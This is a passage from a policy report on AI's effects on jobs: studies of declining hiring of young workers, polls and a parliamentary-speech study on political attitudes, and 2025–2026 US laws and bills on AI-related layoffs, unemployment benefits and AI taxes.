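Payroll records do not include freelancers, some of whom were affected early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs had declined by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

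### Whether the decline began before AI

Graduates who struggle to find a first job are often seeking work that AI can do, but they might have struggled without AI. Employers hired heavily after the pandemic and then pulled back, and higher interest rates made expansion more expensive from 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between jobs more and less exposed to AI appeared before AI was widely used. The gap they find also shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

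Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public data to test how unusual the decline is. For private employers, they compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, and exposed industries with others. Their measure is the change in:

R = (log Yₑ − log Yₒ) − (log Oₑ − log Oₒ)

Y and O are the numbers of young and older workers, and the subscripts e and o stand for exposed and other industries. Subtracting the older workers' figures removes any proportional change that the two age groups share nationally. Shocks to particular industries can still distort the result, because young and older workers may be spread differently across the industries within each group. Logarithms turn growth into amounts that can be added and subtracted, and small changes in them are close to percentage changes.

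Between 2021–22 and the end of 2025, the logarithm of young workers' employment fell by 0.143 in exposed industries and rose by 0.082 in others. For older workers, it rose by 0.023 in exposed industries and by about 0.070 in others, a figure implied by the total. R therefore changed by (−0.143 − 0.082) − (0.023 − 0.070) = −0.178, a relative decline of about 16%.

Meng and Chen then repeated the calculation for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath. The relative declines were about 15% and 18%, so young workers in these industries had fared just as badly long before ChatGPT existed. A separate household survey, which records occupations, showed a recent decline of about 12%, but this almost disappeared when the data were combined differently. Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the decline to AI from their data.

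The comparison with past recessions is a good reason to doubt that the pattern alone shows that AI was the cause. But in those earlier periods, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs. This time older workers' employment held up, and there was no recession between 2023 and 2025 to explain why young people fell behind. The recent decline also exceeded the usual range for periods without a downturn.

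Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer further evidence against the older explanations. By November 2022, employment of young workers exposed to AI had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level relative to other workers, so the relative decline that followed was more than the end of a hiring boom. The gap between exposed young workers and others kept widening well after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

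Studies that track which firms adopted AI could provide clearer evidence, but their findings conflict. Meng and Chen cite one study in which American firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring, and a Danish study that found no such effect on young workers. Another found that adopting an AI coding assistant was associated with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Other research found weaker employment among young adults both with and without degrees, which suggests that the job market is poor for young people in general.

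AI probably explains part of the decline, and the continued widening suggests that its share is growing, though nobody has yet measured that share. The decline also seems limited to people near the start of their careers. Among Americans aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, unemployment was only 2.4% in November 2026.

### How a recession could reveal more displacement

In its 2027 outlook, published in November 2026, Goldman Sachs concluded that the widely feared AI layoffs of 2026 had not come. New claims for unemployment benefits were averaging 195,000 a week, the lowest since records began (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Hiring was also weak, and Goldman's economists expected what they called a "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year before AI began to displace more workers.

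The full effect of AI on jobs may not appear until a recession. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman Sachs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns.

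This is plausible because layoffs are unpleasant and expensive. While sales are growing, a manager can keep someone whose work a program could do. When sales fall, the manager has to cut somebody, and that person is an obvious choice. Once sales recover, the company doesn't need to fill the job again.

Four recessions are a small sample, however, and imports and other changes also reduced routine work during those decades. Goldman does not forecast a recession for 2027, so its prediction may go untested for some time.

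Other observers doubt that a large wave of job losses is coming. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to spend more time checking and supervising AI's work as AI takes over the core tasks of their jobs. The writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep employees for reasons unrelated to output, such as wanting people to boss around or avoiding the guilt of firing them. But a recession would make it much more expensive to keep staff for those reasons, so Hanania's argument is compatible with Goldman's.

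By early December Goldman was reporting somewhat more displacement. Its strategist Sarah Dong wrote that AI's effect on the labour market had become "increasingly visible in recent months" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The effect was still concentrated in a few fields, including marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology.

A recession would also change who is hurt, because reduced hiring mainly affects young people, whereas layoffs reach workers with careers and mortgages. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Goldman research which found that workers aged 35 and over suffer most when AI displaces them. Older people vote more often than the young, so politicians would have more reason to respond.

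But in a recession, many people would also lose their jobs for ordinary reasons. Voters could reasonably blame the government or the central bank, and economists would struggle to correct them. Meng and Chen's results suggest that the usual employment data would look much the same whether or not AI was responsible.

### Why reduced hiring is harder to blame on AI

Cuts in hiring are less visible than layoffs. When a factory closes, people in town know when it happened and which employer was responsible, and they often know some of the workers. The law generally requires advance notice of a mass layoff, and the workers then appear in the count of new unemployment benefit claims. An employer that hires 20 trainees instead of 50 does not have to tell anyone. Most people who have never had a job can't claim unemployment benefits, and those who stay at university instead of looking for work do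 not count as unemployed.

Nobody can identify the 30 people who would have got the other jobs, either. The Stanford researchers' 19% gap is measured against what would have happened if exposed occupations had kept pace, so no applicant can know whether they are part of it. A graduate rejected by dozens of employers might blame the economy, the university or a weak CV. Some applicants will blame AI, but they have no layoff letter that names it.

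These losses are also spread across the country, because graduates looking for office jobs live in many cities. Many of these graduates have parents who can support them for a while. Much of the damage from Chinese imports was hard to see too, because it came from factories hiring fewer young people. People in the affected places still reacted politically, perhaps because the young people who found no work lived in the same towns as the closed factories.

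Insurance may become an exception. An economist quoted in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) said that employment in the industry had fallen for 13 months in a row by November 2026. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts that month, the most Challenger has ever recorded for them, and some openly link AI to their staffing plans. In a city such as Hartford, Connecticut, where insurers are major employers, continued cuts could look much more like the loss of a factory.

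## What voters and 33 parliaments say about AI and work

By autumn 2026 AI had displaced few American workers, but most American adults already thought it was developing too fast. By contrast, legislators who discussed AI and work in 33 national parliaments mostly wanted to expand its use. So did radical-right parties, which had gained votes from people exposed to automation by robots.

### Most Americans think AI is developing too fast

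The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect American workers in its approach to AI, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told the reporters that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

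These answers give politicians little guidance. Someone who wants the government to protect workers may be thinking of retraining, unemployment benefits or a ban. About half of adults also rated technological innovation as highly important, so at least about three in ten must have wanted both worker protection and innovation.

People worry more about workers in general than about themselves. In *What is Work For?*, a survey of four countries, 37% of workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years, and 60% thought it unlikely. Ladreit found the same pattern in Americans' reactions to factory automation.

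### Opinion and salience

AP-NORC asked people to rate goals for AI policy, but not to weigh AI against prices, health care or immigration, so a high rating does not mean AI would change anyone's vote. Asking people to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list, is a better test of salience because they have to think of AI themselves.

Americans hardly mentioned automation when a survey asked them that kind of question in 2016. In late 2024, few of the people Battiston and colleagues surveyed signed a petition on AI, though most wanted politicians to intervene. These results show that people can hold a view on an issue while giving it little priority. But both predate the public argument over AI in 2026, so they don't show how large that gap was by the midterm elections or how it had changed during the year.

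Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling it. AI is therefore unlikely to decide many votes between the parties, though either could gain by being the first to persuade people that it would protect them. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres had already become prominent in major midterm races. AI may therefore affect elections through data centres before it does so through jobs.

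### Support for regulation across occupations

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. They had to choose between proposals because people who rate goals one at a time can say that everything matters.

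The proposals differed in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. For example, people might choose between national safety rules written by a government and international rules written by firms to promote innovation. The survey combined these features at random, so how often people chose proposals with a given feature shows that feature's effect.

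People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Who would write the rules and at what level mattered less, with gaps of about 3 points each. The preference for safety was just as clear for AI at work as for policing and warfare. But for AI at work, people had no clear preference between rules written by governments and by firms, so some of those who want it to be safer might accept company policies instead of laws. "Safety" could also cover injuries or surveillance as well as lost jobs.

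Lundgren and Tallberg separately asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3 overall and 5.4 in the United States. Occupation made no clear difference. Compared with people outside the labour force, professionals and managers scored 0.08 points lower, other skilled non-manual workers 0.01 lower and manual workers 0.09 lower. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, so differences much larger than a quarter of a point are unlikely.

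Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worries about displacement are widely shared rather than concentrated in a few occupations. They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The occupational groups are so broad that a translator and a surgeon could fall into the same one. The calculation also compares people who see AI as equally risky, and those who saw a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw a low one. If translators want regulation because their exposure to AI makes them see it as risky, the calculation removes the effect it is supposed to find. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this analysis in advance, and they label it exploratory.

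They also found that the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker among elite respondents, those with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, than among people with none of these. The 2023 LessWrong post had predicted that professionals would use their closeness to power to hold AI back. These results give that prediction little support so far, although elite respondents preferred government rules to company rules more strongly than others did.

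### Fear of replacement and political attitudes

For *What is Work For?*, Julian Jacobs of Oxford University and Google DeepMind surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, which develops AI, supported the survey. The Indian respondents were mostly urban, and 77% had degrees, so they do not represent India's workforce.

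Jacobs grouped workers by what they valued most in their jobs. Purpose came first for 33%, pay and benefits for 26%, community for 23% and status for 17%. In all four groups, how likely workers thought AI was to replace them had no clear link to voting for a right-wing or populist party. Workers who thought replacement more likely were also less pessimistic about AI's effect on their country's politics, by 0.08 to 0.30 standard deviations for each standard deviation of expected replacement.

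This result makes more sense given that the question asked how likely replacement was, not how bad it would be. Among workers who expected AI to replace them, about half of those who mainly valued purpose, community or status thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who mainly valued pay. Some people who expect AI to take their job apparently expect to find another in the same industry.

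Workers who expected AI to harm their whole industry were also more pessimistic about its effect on politics, by 0.41 to 0.54 standard deviations for each standard deviation of expected harm. Part of this link probably reflects people's general mood about AI, because both answers came from the same set of questions. But the pattern was similar in a separate set of questions answered by about 1,500 workers in the United Kingdom. Those who expected more harm to their industry agreed more strongly that the system is rigged for the rich and powerful, by 0.15 to 0.30 standard deviations.

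Even these workers were no more likely to support right-wing or populist parties. Among those who mainly valued purpose, each standard deviation increase in expected harm was associated with about 18% lower odds of supporting such parties. In the United Kingdom, workers who expected more harm also tended to support redistribution more, and this association was clear among those who mainly valued purpose or pay.

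This differs from the pattern with robots, but both results can be true. Anelli and colleagues estimated how vulnerable people were over many years of elections, whether or not they knew it, while Jacobs surveyed people's expectations during one summer, before most of them had lost anything. The survey can't separate cause from effect, since people who already distrust politics may expect worse from AI.

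The same survey bears on whether compensation could reduce the demand for limits. Jacobs asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their job. About three quarters would leave for their current salary or less, while 20% would refuse even 120% of it. Jacobs concludes that income support may be necessary but would not replace what people get from work besides money. The refusals support that view, but so many people would accept that a generous enough payment might satisfy most workers. Unemployment benefits usually fall well short of a full salary, though, and workers who are dismissed may feel differently from those who choose to leave.

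### How Chueri and Törnberg classified 1.5 million speeches

Parliamentary speeches complement surveys of what voters might support by showing what parties offer them. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, using the lower chamber where a parliament has two.

They first searched for words related to AI and automation in many languages and found 19,411 speeches. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to identify those that connected the technology to work, which left 5,317. For each one, the model recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and which responses the speaker proposed. They gave the model the text in its original language and withheld the speaker's party, whether that party was in government, and the study's hypotheses.

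The lead human coder also classified 538 speeches and agreed with the model 97.8% of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.95. For the proposed responses, the model's F1 score, which falls when it misses a label or adds a wrong one, was 0.88 out of 1. A second person then coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and kappa fell to 0.68.

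This is accurate enough to compare broad groups of parties, but less reliable for rare or borderline cases. A legislator who talked about job losses without using any of the search terms would not appear in the results.

### What legislators proposed

Legislators paid more attention to AI over this period. The search picked out 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of these speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.19% to 0.57%.

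The table shows how often legislators proposed each response and which topics came up most within it.

| Response | Share of all proposed responses | Most common topics within it |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling AI | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39.1%), help with adoption and public-sector capacity (31.3%) |
| Regulating or restricting AI | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and media (36.1%), protecting jobs from displacement (27.2%) |
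| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees (45.6%), AI talent and research (28.9%) |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64.0%), shorter working hours (36.0%) |

Regulating or restricting AI made up 21.8% of proposed responses, but that share overstates how many legislators wanted limits to save jobs. Much of it concerned copyright, and almost a quarter of it concerned rules meant to be compatible with innovation. Protecting jobs from displacement made up 27.2% of it, or about 6% of all proposed responses. Legislators mentioned compensation 125 times, which implies about 5,400 proposed responses in total, so only around 320 of the 1.5 million speeches called for protecting jobs from displacement. This estimate is rough because the researchers used a computer to group similar summaries into topics, and they treat those topics as exploratory.

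Legislators' lack of interest in compensation is more surprising, because political scientists had mostly expected parties to argue about how to support people who lose work to technology. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the people who have lost out to AI may still be too few for parties to compete for. If so, compensation may become a bigger issue as more people lose work. For now, parties are arguing about how far and how fast AI should spread, which is the argument that could lead to limits.

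### Which parties call AI a threat to work

Some countries' legislators were gloomier than others, so a simple count could mistake a national difference for a party one. Those in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy described AI as a threat relatively often, while those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly towards opportunity. To separate the two, Chueri and Törnberg used a model that can be written in simplified form as:

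log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = baseline + year + party family + country + party

Here p is the probability that a speech has a given feature, such as describing AI as a threat. A party family is a group of similar parties in different countries, such as greens or conservatives. The other terms account for what is typical of a year, a country or a single party, so the family term captures what similar parties have in common.

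The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and a probability of one third means odds of 1 to 2, which are 18 times lower. The radical left and the parties of the right differed by roughly this much in how often they described AI as a threat to work.

| Party family | Speeches describing AI as a threat to work | Speeches describing it as an opportunity | Main response |
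|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Fewer than a third | Regulating or restricting AI |
| Greens | More than describe an opportunity | Fewer than describe a threat | Evenly split between restricting and enabling |
| Social democrats | About as many as describe an opportunity | About as many as describe a threat | Enabling AI |
| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives and the radical right | About a third | 80% to 86% | Enabling AI |

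The percentages cover only speeches that took a clear view, and they can add up to more than 100% because a speaker can mention both sides. Party families differed much less in how often they talked about AI and work, so none of them dominates the subject.

Social democrats are split on AI. Those who described it as a threat generally wanted to regulate it, while those who described it as an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted to enable it. Others accepted that AI would displace workers and proposed to help them adapt. One of these, a speaker from Britain's Labour Party in 2025, emphasised free AI training.

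Parties disagree about AI more than their voters seem to. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear link between economic left-right views and support for regulating AI. Many voters on the right may therefore want more regulation than their parties offer, although the two studies cover different countries and measure different things.

### Why the radical right's position matters

If AI leads people to vote for the radical right, as robots did in Western Europe, those votes will go to parties that currently want more AI. Job losses could then change who governs without leading to any limits on AI, or even help a government that speeds up AI adoption.

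Chueri and Törnberg think parties fit new subjects into themes they already use. Radical-right parties talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries, and they can easily use both themes to argue for adopting AI. Workplace regulation and union rights fit less well with their usual themes. These parties can also blame immigrants or elites for people's insecurity without mentioning AI.

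These parties could still change their positions, as Republicans did on trade. European nationalists, for example, could attack American AI companies as foreign. Chueri and Törnberg's data end in April 2026, when few workers anywhere had lost their jobs to AI, so the parties had not yet faced many displaced voters.

### Parties in government favour adoption more

Parties in government were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to propose enabling it, while opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation. The difference remained when Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year, but it was smaller than the differences between party families.

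Governments have reasons to favour AI adoption, because voters hold them responsible for growth and because they buy AI for public services and write national AI strategies. A party that demands limits in opposition may therefore want them less once it can pass them. But the study compares parties in government with parties in opposition, and does not show that taking office changes a party's position. Some politicians do in office what they promised as candidates, as Trump did with tariffs.

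### Who could carry a demand for limits

The radical left supports limits most consistently, but it seldom governs alone, so in most countries it would need allies. Greens are divided but could support some limits. Social democrats matter most because they are large enough to lead governments in many countries and many of their legislators already describe AI as a threat. They would probably have to start supporting strong limits before a national parliament passed them to protect jobs. They also have close ties to unions, which have won limits on machines even without widespread job losses.

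The United States has no large party of the radical left, so the demand would have to come from within one of the two main parties. Democratic voters are more worried about the pace of AI, so their party is the more likely source. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. Chueri and Törnberg's data cover only the House, so they omit Sanders's Senate speeches and may understate how much American politicians talk about the threat. Most Republican voters also think AI is moving too fast, so Republican leaders who opposed limits would be at odds with them, but those voters may care more about other issues.

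Legislators' speeches are an imperfect guide to what they will pass. Legislators risk little by demanding limits in a speech, just as members of Congress risked little by casting protectionist votes they expected to lose. A legislator who has never mentioned AI may still vote for a limit if a union or a party leader asks. Drivers and dockworkers also won their limits from state governments and employers, so enthusiasm for AI in national parliaments is weak evidence about what a state legislature will do.

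## Laws written for AI job losses, 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, three American states had required employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs, and California had reserved some public education jobs for humans. Congress had passed no law on AI and jobs, though members had introduced bills with measures ranging from layoff reporting to taxes on AI. Most of these laws and bills leave employers free to replace workers with AI.

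### Disclosure in New York, Connecticut and Congress

New York's labour department added a question about AI to WARN notices in 2025, and no employer named AI in the first year. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said employers needed clear guidance on which layoffs count and whether they have to answer. Until then, he said, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Employers also have little reason to name AI on a public notice, since doing so mostly invites criticism.

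Connecticut included a similar question in a broader AI law, Public Act 26-15, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in June 2026. Employers must disclose whether the job cuts in a WARN notice are connected to AI or other new technology, and must tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. The law took effect in October and has been in force for only two months, too short a time to judge its effect.

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. Large employers and federal agencies would have to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026, but the proposal was still a bill in December.

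An employer may not know how many layoffs AI caused. Suppose an insurer installs claims-processing software, loses a large customer and merges two offices in the same quarter, then dismisses 60 people. No records would show how many of them would have kept their jobs without the software. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a research organisation's review of six federal bills, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Representative Sara Jacobs, who co-sponsors the House version, argues that lawmakers need the data because nobody knows when or how far AI will change work. A rough count would still be more useful than New York's count of zero, if employers answered.

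### How California's disclosure law lost its rule on hiring

California's SB 951 was a much stronger bill before the legislature removed parts of it, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show. State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced the bill, the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026.

| | Early version | Law as signed |
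|---|---|---|
| Notice before layoffs caused by AI | 90 days | 60 days, as for any mass layoff |
| Smallest layoff that requires notice | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 workers within 30 days, at a site with at least 75 |
| An employer stops hiring for a job because of AI | It must notify the state | The state must report on the practice by January 2028 |
| Other jobs with the same employer | Affected workers get the first bid, if the employer has more than 100 workers | No rule |
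| Dismissal during the notice period | Only for a substantiated cause | No new rule |
| New penalties | Up to 60 days' back pay per worker and a fine of $500 a day | None |

Employers had objected to the scope of the early version of SB 951. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, called its threshold of 25 workers notably low, since the existing law on layoff notices starts at 50. The legislature raised the threshold to 50. A company that replaces 40 people with a chatbot therefore does not have to report the layoffs under SB 951, and neither does one that dismisses 45 people in March and another 45 in May.

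For larger layoffs, the law requires more than New York does. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the employer's notice must state how many layoffs are substantially due to AI or other automation, in which occupations and where. It must also list the job functions that the technology will take over and the type of system involved. The state's employment department will publish summaries of the notices and a statewide total every quarter.

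But employers must give the extra information only if AI caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part", and the law does not define a substantial part. An employer could describe the same cuts as a reorganisation. Existing law allows a fine of up to $500 a day for failing to give notice, or up to $30,000 over 60 days. It is unclear whether a notice that wrongly leaves out AI would count as failing to give notice.

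The most important provision removed from the bill was the duty to report a stop in hiring. Employers seem to have displaced young Americans mainly by recruiting fewer of them, which a count of layoffs misses. According to Kaufman Dolowich (2026), another law firm, the bill still included this duty in early August, though only where AI was the whole cause. It was gone when both chambers passed the bill on August 31. If the quarterly totals turn out low, politicians may conclude that AI is displacing few people when employers have instead stopped advertising jobs.

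The law's text sets no starting date, and most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them. Giella gives the starting date as July 2027, but July 1, 2027 is the starting date of SB 947, a different law on AI at work that Newsom signed the same day.

### Senator Wyden's unemployment trigger

The most detailed plan for compensation is the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill. Ron Wyden of Oregon released it on October 23, 2026, with three other Democrats, including the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer. Under the bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026).

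Wyden's bill builds on a 2025 proposal that reached 52 weeks in four steps, listed in the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator Michael Bennet's office. The last column below shows how many more Americans would have to be unemployed than in November 2026, when the rate was 4.0%, if the labour force stayed the same size.

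| Unemployment rate | Extra weeks of benefits | Increase in unemployed people |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 2.5 million |
| 6.5% | 26 | 4.2 million |
| 7.5% | 39 | 5.9 million |
| 8.5% | 52 | 7.6 million |

The 2025 proposal added these weeks to the regular 26, so a worker at the highest step could have received 78 weeks of benefits. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes Wyden's bill as doubling benefits to 52 weeks. The new bill may be less generous than its predecessor, but more likely the press accounts leave out the regular weeks.

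Under the 2025 proposal, the first 13 extra weeks would also start if the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months, rose at least half a point above its lowest three-month average of the past year. From a low of 4.0%, an average of 4.5% would be enough, and the monthly rate had been that high as recently as November 2025. A modest rise could therefore have triggered the first step, but the 52 weeks would require unemployment to more than double.

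A trigger based on the unemployment rate avoids arguments about what caused each layoff. But it also reacts to recessions unrelated to AI, and it may miss job losses from AI when the labour force is shrinking.

The bill would partly help people whom the trigger misses, through a jobseeker's allowance for those outside the regular system, such as gig workers. The 2025 version set the allowance at $250 a week for 26 weeks and would have let people entering the labour force claim it from the age of 19. A graduate who had never found a job would have qualified, whereas Trade Adjustment Assistance offered such people nothing.

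Another part, called Transition Wages, would support people displaced by technological change for up to 26 more weeks while they retrain. Blake also cites a report that income support during retraining could last up to two years. Transition Wages depends on showing that technology caused the job loss, and a similar difficulty in showing the cause kept many workers from claiming trade assistance.

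The bill would replace a smaller share of earnings for well-paid workers. States would have to replace 75% of a person's earnings up to a cap, which could be as low as two-thirds of the state's average wage. Where the average is $1,200 a week, the cap could be $800. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would receive $750, but someone who had earned $2,000 might receive only $800, or 40% of their old pay. White-collar workers were more likely to expect AI to replace them, which means that many of the people most worried about AI would lose more than half their income even under this bill.

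Wyden's draft may never take effect. Republicans controlled the Senate when he released it, and Blake thinks it is unlikely to pass without their support. If it passes, its minimum standards would apply by January 2028 at the latest.

### Taxes on AI to pay for displaced workers

Wyden released a tax package alongside the benefits bill. It would put an excise tax on companies that operate data centres and end several tax breaks, including research credits and the faster write-off of equipment costs, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). In Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026), Wyden presents the revenue as a way to support workers displaced by AI.

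The package's data centre tax could slow AI development, unlike the benefits it would pay for. Companies train and run AI models in data centres, so the tax would make each new model more expensive, by an amount that depends on the rate. Wyden's stated aim is to raise money, and a tax that stopped companies from building data centres would raise very little.

Senator Mark Kelly proposed a similar exchange in September 2026, in a bill that would tax large technology companies to fund job training and a stronger safety net. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements published by Kelly's office, lists the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers as supporters. The Teamsters had fought to keep driverless vehicles off the road, so the union's support for compensation evidently did not mean it had given up on limits.

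A House bill would tax tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process and that companies usually charge for. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would start at rates of 2% and 3% while unemployment is at or below 5%, and rise as unemployment increases.

At those starting rates, the tax would hardly affect an employer's decision. If a company could pay $2,000 a year for AI to do a job that costs $50,000, a 3% tax would add $60. The rates would have to rise enormously before keeping the worker became cheaper. But the tax could rise without another vote in Congress, so it could respond to job losses faster than the tariffs on China did.

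Senator Brian Schatz has drafted something similar for public services, according to Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*, a brief second-hand report. One draft would trigger an automatic government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. Another would tax AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining, with income support and health coverage during training.

### SB 947 restricts firing by AI, not firing because of AI

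California's best-known new limit, the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), bans employers from using AI to fire or discipline workers without human oversight (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). It does not stop an employer from dismissing people because AI can do their work.

If a warehouse's software rates a worker as too slow, for example, the employer may not dismiss them based only on that rating. If the rating is the main reason for the dismissal, a person must review it and find other support for the decision. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) adds that workers would have a right to know that AI was used and could ask to see the data. But the law does not protect night-shift workers if the warehouse buys robots and a manager decides to close their shift.

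The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored SB 947. Newsom had vetoed a broader version, SB 7, in 2025. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 947 narrower, though at that stage it still banned some systems that infer sensitive facts about workers or predict their behaviour. LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) shows that the Senate first passed the bill in May by 29 votes to 9, and that all four legislators named on it were Democrats.

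Employers' lawyers say the rules are vague. The employer-side firm Fisher Phillips objected that SB 7 banned relying "solely" on a system but allowed relying on it "primarily", without defining the difference. SB 947 still depends on that distinction, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). A cautious employer can avoid the problem by having a manager examine every dismissal, which takes time but is roughly what the unions wanted.

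The law may preserve some work for supervisors. It could also lead managers to approve whatever the software recommends, and inspectors would struggle to tell a quick approval from a real review.

### Jobs that California reserved for people

Other laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 do restrict replacement, but only in particular jobs. Merchant lists these:

- Administrators at California State University may not replace faculty with AI.
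- Employees and contractors of public schools must be human.
- Licensed health workers must remain the decision-makers in clinical settings.

The schools law looks the hardest to evade because nobody has to prove why a teacher lost a job. Under the law, any employee or contractor the work requires must be a person. Schools can still buy AI software and have each teacher use it with a larger class.

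How well a ban protects jobs at the university will depend largely on what counts as replacing someone. A ban that covers only dismissals would still let the university leave a retired professor's post empty and use an AI tutor for the same course, which would mean one fewer job.

The rule on clinical decisions protects the role of licensed staff more than the number of jobs. A hospital can let AI read scans or suggest treatments as long as a licensed person decides. If each nurse or doctor then handles more patients, the hospital may need fewer of them, but it can't remove them entirely, which limits its savings. The dockworkers' rule of one operator per crane is stricter because it fixes the staffing level.

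None of these laws reserves jobs for humans in marketing, graphic design, customer service or technology, where workers had lost most. Teachers and nurses, whom the laws protect, had strong unions and worked in fields where the state already decided who may practise. Merchant credits the California Nurses Association, among others, for the new laws. This supports the earlier evidence from docks and taxis that organisation matters more for winning protection than the number of jobs already lost.

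In 2026, Newsom vetoed some of the bills the unions wanted. One would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI. Another would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. Both would have given workers more chance to resist a system before it became routine.

### Subsidies and union contracts

California is also paying some employers to keep staff. The Community NEWS Act gives news outlets a tax credit of $20,000 a year for each of their first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each one after that. An outlet with eight full-time reporters could claim $145,000, and would lose $30,000 of that if it replaced two of them with AI. Matt Pearce, who campaigned for the law at Rebuild Local News, argues that this changes the financial case for automation. The law does not ban replacing reporters with AI,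 and because $15,000 is well below a salary, AI could still be cheaper.

Journalists have also used a contract to limit AI. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an arbitration case brought by their union forced Politico's owner to shut down two AI tools. The tools had produced reports full of errors without editorial review. The complaint was about quality and procedure, so an accurate tool with an editor in charge might have been allowed to stay.

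The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, has called for protection against any layoff or pay cut that results from AI. None of California's 2026 laws gives workers in general that protection.

### Dismissal for automation in China

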